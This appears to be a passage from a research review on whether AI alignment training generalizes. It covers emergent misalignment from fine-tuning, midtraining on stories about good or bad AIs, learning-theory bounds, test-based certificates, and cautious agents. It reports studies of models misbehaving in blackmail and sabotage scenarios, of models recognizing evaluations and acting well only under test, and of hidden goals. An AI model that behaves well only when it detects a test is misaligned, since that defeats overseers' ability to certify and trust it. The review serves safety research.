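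Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for any run that fitted the data better than another while behaving better on other subjects. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest such advantage was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. The better a model learned the bad advice, the worse it generally behaved elsewhere. They tested only one model, one dataset and one kind of adjustment, so there may be narrower solutions that these schedules do not reach. The slope of this relationship was flatter when only late layers were trained, which suggests that such solutions exist.

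Zhang and colleagues also provide independent support for using the untuned model to make predictions. From its activations on a test question, they could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning. In a middle layer, the overlap between a test prompt and the training prompts explained about 84% of the variation in how similarly fine-tuning shifted their activations, compared with about 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. This is the closest the similarity view has come to a mechanism, though it explains changes in activations and not yet bad answers.

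Zhang and colleagues found that the same questions did not go wrong to the same degree across different sets of bad data, so the untuned model cannot fully explain the errors.

### Does good behaviour fade with distance?

All of these experiments taught models to behave badly. The best evidence that the effects of training on good behaviour fade with distance from the training data is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 machine-written documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a choice and act well. They trained a second copy on as many documents in which AIs act badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training,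 which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

On multiple-choice questions much like the scenarios in the training documents, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which are slightly less similar to the documents. In most tests of open conversation, these two models scored about the same. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable.

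The similarity view predicts this pattern, but some details fit it badly. In the conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as the model trained on neither. In one of these tests, stories about bad AIs helped more than stories about good ones. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the whole subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, resemblance between trained and tested behaviour does not explain these results.

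Anthropic found the opposite with its constitution documents and stories, whose benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

| | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs choosing a good or a bad action, with the reason | Claude's constitution, and stories that narrate an AI's reasoning and state of mind |
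| Amount | About 340 million tokens | 14 million tokens of stories in one experiment; about 30 million, plus other documents, in another |
| Later training | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training | Chat examples, followed in the persistence test by reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Comparison | Good documents, bad documents and none | Documents and none |
| Main tests | Multiple choice, conversation and agent tasks | Scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone |

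The later training is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct that the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to unrelated problems. The content of the documents may matter too, because Anthropic's describe, often by name, the character that its later training reinforces. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's 340 million tokens were too few, a possibility OpenAI raises, because Anthropic saw a clear improvement from 14 million.

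The results also conflict less than they seem to. When OpenAI ran a slightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario, the model that had read about good AIs did better than the one that had read about bad AIs, and both did substantially better than the model that had read neither. Kutasov and colleagues compared documents only with no documents, so some of their improvement might also come from the documents' subject rather than the good behavior they depict. Running Anthropic's procedure with stories about badly behaved AIs would test this.

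Another Anthropic experiment challenges any account of generalization based only on the fine-tuning data. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can generalize to different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications of how they should behave. Both models had the same fine-tuning examples and test questions, so the text of the questions was equally similar to the text of the examples in each case. A defender of the similarity view can reply that similarity depends on the model's activations, which the documents may have changed.

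Defenders of the similarity view can give the same reply about Anthropic's advice data, which worked as well as near-copies of the test. The model may represent a user's dilemma and an AI's own dilemma in similar ways, which is plausible and could be checked with the method of Li and colleagues. Without such measurements, the view risks being circular, because cases could be called similar only because the behaviour spread to them.

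### Doubts about the measurements

Fine-tuning datasets can differ in ways researchers do not intend. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove the resulting misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

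Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so this finding does not make it a mirage, despite the paper's title. The artefact concerned the cure, and they found it in a single model. Tests of whether good training lasts could still have the same problem, because the good and bad examples may differ in length or style as well as in conduct.

A matched control, trained on the same prompts but with good answers, is the natural way to check whether bad answers cause misalignment, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They also trained matched controls for 12 of the datasets, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the bad answers caused the effect. The exception is insecure code, the dataset that started research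 on emergent misalignment. Its usual control, secure code, shares less than 5% of its prompts.

Benign data may not always be harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum. Even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated ones caused more. Nobody has explained why these good answers did harm when the good answers Domingues and colleagues used did not.

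Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions from the trained field. They compared these results with the misalignment rate on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of misbehaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, yet discriminated more than before that training. A distance or a probit line could therefore predict an overall rate accurately and still miss the behaviour that a developer cares about.

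The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the scoring rules. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same 547,156 answers in two ways and found 25.4% unsafe by their own rules but 4.3% by those of Betley and colleagues. The straight-line relationship held under both sets of rules, which makes it more credible than any single rate.

Domingues and colleagues found the largest differences between models. Averaged over the same 13 datasets, the increase in misbehaviour ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's increase may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tasks also fell. Qwen's misbehaviour may have barely increased because the fine-tuning method left an important part of its unusual architecture untouched. The similarity view does not yet include either factor, and a forecast that ignored them would be badly wrong for both models.

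## The view that generalization must be derived from stated assumptions

Researchers found the probit lines and the effect of distance by measuring current models, and future models may not follow the same patterns. On a third view, researchers must therefore state what they assume about the data, the network and the training method, and prove what follows about generalization. If a forecast then fails, at least one of those assumptions was false, so researchers know to check them.

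*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) supports this view by comparing neural networks to steam engines. Engineers first built steam engines by tinkering, but as they pushed them to extreme pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and making the engines safe required thermodynamics. The paper acknowledges the opposing argument that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of this kind, so alignment may not need one either. The comparison is inconclusive because it doesn't show that anyone can find a usable theory of neural networks.

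### Why past success is not enough

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that counting the functions that fit the training data does not favour any answer for a new input. Suppose an unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions fit these facts, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0.

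The past success of a learning method, such as one that prefers simple functions, supports its future use only if one assumes that future problems resemble past ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to whole problems as well as to single inputs. Likewise, a probit line that fits five models supports a forecast for a sixth only if the sixth resembles them in the ways that matter.

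They apply this to safety by inventing the word "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, every safe training example is also saferous, so the data cannot distinguish safety from saferousness. Most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training, can be understood as violating such a condition.

Networks do generalize, so the argument is only about what justifies expecting them to. Ebtekar and colleagues themselves assume a preference for short programs, given all the information the learner already has. This assumption leads to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run, and they leave its use in safety to future work. AISI, by contrast, wants guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware.

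### Guarantees when the situations change

Standard learning theory derives guarantees by assuming that the training examples and all later examples come from one fixed distribution. For a model trained on chat, such a guarantee covers new chats but not the model's first use of a payment tool.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions in a changed distribution. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

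new error ≤ old error + distance between the distributions + joint error

Two classifiers of the kind in use may disagree at different rates in the old situations and the new ones. The distance is the largest difference between these rates for any pair, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The joint error is the smallest sum of old error and new error that a single classifier of this kind can achieve.

Suppose the old error is 1%, the distance is 4% and the joint error is 2%. The new error is then at most 7%, a useful limit. But a rule against helping with harm and a rule that only requires typing a refusal give the same answer in every chat. If they give different answers in 97% of situations with tools, the distance is at least 97%. The bound is then at least 100%, which every classifier satisfies.

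Large networks make this problem worse. They are so flexible that if a network can distinguish the old situations from the new ones, two versions of it can agree in all the old situations and disagree in all the new ones, which makes the distance 1. The bound is still correct, but it takes the worst case over every classifier the network could become, including ones that training would never produce. Li and colleagues instead computed their distance from the activations of the particular model they were studying, which may be why it had some predictive value. A developer also can't estimate the joint error without knowing the right answers in the new situations.

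### Which solution training prefers

A more useful theory would predict which of the fitting solutions training will reach. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, does this for Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner does not pick one setting of a network's weights (its internal numbers). It gives every setting a probability and raises the probability of those that fit the data. A solution is then a region of similar settings, and the learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy:

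free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss (how badly it predicts them), and log is the natural logarithm. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's complexity. It is lower when more of the nearby settings of the weights work almost as well.

As an invented example, suppose an accurate solution has an average loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 50. With 100,000 examples, its advantage from lower loss is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, while its penalty for extra complexity is 50 × log 100,000, or about 576, so the learner selects the simple solution. With 1,000,000 examples, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is about 691, so the learner selects the accurate one. The switch comes at about 670,000 examples. A developer who stopped at 100,000 could get a shortcut even though the intended behaviour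 fits the data better.

If both solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and only the complexity terms remain. More data of the same kind then only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. This resembles CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. The formula may also explain why moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped so much. Suppose running right adds 1 to the loss in each of those levels, or 0.02 on average. Over 100,000 levels this adds up to 2,000, which outweighs a complexity penalty of 576. This is only an illustration, because the CoinRun agents were trained with reinforcement learning and the formula describes Bayesian inference.

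Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect that aligned behaviour is often the more complex solution. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a cruder rule could satisfy most training examples. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

Real training also differs from Bayesian inference because it adjusts a single network in many small steps and need not end at the most probable solution. The best evidence that the theory still applies comes from an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, in which Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to solve regression problems given in the prompt. Training first approached a solution with a low estimated λ and then moved to one with a higher λ, as the formula would predict if further training acts like more data. In this case the simple solution generalized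 while the complex one had memorized the training problems, so a preference for simplicity can also help.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the model's own actions affect which data it sees next. AISI lists as an open question whether measuring λ during training can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty.

### Why safety may generalize less well than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, derive a result closer to alignment. They consider a controller that steers a simple mathematical system, and each task specifies which deviations to penalize most. An ordinary controller minimizes the expected penalty, while a safe one also guards against the worst possible disturbances. They ask how much the best controller can change when the task changes slightly, because a controller that changes sharply between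 similar tasks is usually harder to learn from a limited number of tasks.

Under three technical conditions, they prove that the safe controller's sensitivity is at least a certain multiple of the ordinary controller's. The multiple can be arbitrarily large, so safety may fail on new tasks even if the agent learned it perfectly on the training tasks. For some systems, however, the multiple is below one, and in those cases the theorem does not show that safety is harder.

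Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter. The other, a language model with about a billion parameters, imitated GPT-5.2 on customer-record tasks. Lower errors mean closer imitation:

| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
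| Quadcopter | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The language-model result is more relevant. The unsafe behaviour carried over almost completely, while the safe behaviour did not. But the errors measure distance from the teacher rather than harm, the model is tiny by current standards, and the work covers only imitation learning. The result supports the direction of the effect in the theorem but doesn't show how large the effect is in frontier models.

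### Testing requirements that were not in training

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing the single training objective with a large population of separate requirements. Each requirement has a distribution of examples, a loss that scores behaviour from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. Developers train a model on some of the requirements, aiming for it to satisfy the rest as well. They call the framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from sampled examples.

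Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. It can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving better, even as it gets worse at handling rare hazards. If handling hazards is a separate requirement, better ordinary driving cannot make up for failing it. For a chatbot with a payment tool, one requirement might be to make no payment without the user's approval. The loss would be 1 for each unapproved payment and 0 otherwise, the examples would be situations that involve the tool, and the threshold might be 0.01.

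To test a finished model, evaluators draw new requirements at random from the population and test each on new examples. They accept the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement. The test needs:

examples per requirement = log 2 / (2 × margin²)

number of requirements = 2 × log(1 / risk) / share

Suppose the evaluators want 95% confidence (a risk of 0.05) of catching any model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 (the margin) on more than 5% of requirements (the share). After rounding up, they need 35 examples for each of 120 requirements, or 4,200 in all.

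If the model violates a requirement by more than the margin, 35 examples will reveal the violation at least half the time. If it violates more than 5% of requirements by that much, each randomly drawn requirement has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing a violation. The chance that the model passes all 120 is then at most 0.975¹²⁰, or about 4.8%.

A model that is worse than the stated limit has less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a passing model is within the limit also depends on how many of the tested models are bad, so it is not necessarily 95%. The guarantee holds for networks of any size and any training method, which is an advantage over the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. But if developers use the results to improve the model, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

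A margin of 0.1 is also far too loose when the harm is serious. In the payment example, a model could make unapproved payments in 11% of cases and still be within the margin. With a margin of 0.01, the test needs 3,466 examples per requirement, or 415,920 in all. Also reducing the share of violated requirements from 5% to 0.1% raises the total to about 20.8 million.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method for training a model to satisfy all the training requirements, by repeatedly giving more weight to those it handles badly. They assume that some model can satisfy nearly every requirement by a margin, and that training reliably finds a good model for each weighting. Even under these assumptions, the result does not extend to requirements outside the training set. The main question they leave open is how many requirements a model must be trained on before it will satisfy the others,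 which is essentially a more precise form of AISI's question.

They also leave open whether the requirements capture what people want. A thousand near-duplicate requirements could miss something important. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements and search for missing ones, but the agent might have the same blind spots as the model it tests.

### When the tests differ from real use

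A certificate of this kind covers only the population from which evaluators draw the tests. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) identifies two assumptions on which alignment training relies. The first is that good behaviour in training carries over to real situations. The second is that it carries over when developers connect the model to a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it act as an agent. Tests drawn entirely from chat don't check either assumption. Evaluators could draw tests from actual use instead, but the way people use a model changes after its release.

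A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, they found a direction in the activations that distinguished test prompts from real users' messages. At the best layer, using this direction to rank one prompt of each kind gave the correct order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this may reflect differences in style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary messages, but a model could still use style to decide how to behave.

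At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model recognized the test, and what a model wrote was only weakly related to the internal signal. Evaluators therefore can't rule out test recognition by reading the output. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated.

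It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognizes that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, an AI safety organization, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. The findings may be compatible, because what a model says doesn't reliably show what it has recognized.

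Even the possibility that a model can recognize tests is a serious problem for a certificate. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and badly otherwise, is saferous in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense. If it recognizes every test, it will pass 120 requirements or 120 million, and the certificate's arithmetic will be correct even though the model behaves badly outside tests.

### Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations

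If nobody can guarantee good behaviour in every new situation, an agent could instead learn to notice unfamiliar situations and take fewer risks in them. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research agenda based on this idea. In one example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface finds a vase there. Its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot can't work out which is right, however capable it is. It should ask a person, or do something known to be safe until help arrives.

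Plaut and colleagues proved that this can work under stated assumptions. The most important assumption is that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, though less reliably the less similar they are. Under this and some standard conditions, an agent that can ask a mentor for help will in the long run do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable. A second theorem covers an agent that has no mentor but has a safe fallback action. It assumes that rewards change gradually with distance from familiar states and that states are drawn independently from one distribution.

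These assumptions are close to the similarity view, so any evidence for that view also supports the theorems. But the first theorem requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, and Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to a prompt could greatly change a fine-tuned model's answer without changing the question's meaning. For language models, any suitable measure of similarity would have to treat the prompts with and without those tokens as far apart.

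Detecting unfamiliar situations is also difficult in practice. In CoinRun, Plaut and colleagues let the agent hand control to a mentor when it was unsure. Several established detection methods did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because a small coin in a new place is a much subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer a level took, the more likely the agent was to have asked. This works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, and if the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

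Results with language models are more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 models as agents on 144 simulated tasks with tools. Instructing the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. They did not test an instruction that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not be what helped.

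A model with a hidden goal could choose not to ask for help. Plaut accepts this and intends the approach as part of alignment training, not as a way to catch misaligned models after release. An agent trained to be uncertain about its own objective would have a reason to ask. But its caution would also be a trained behaviour, and it would have to persist in the situations that training did not cover.
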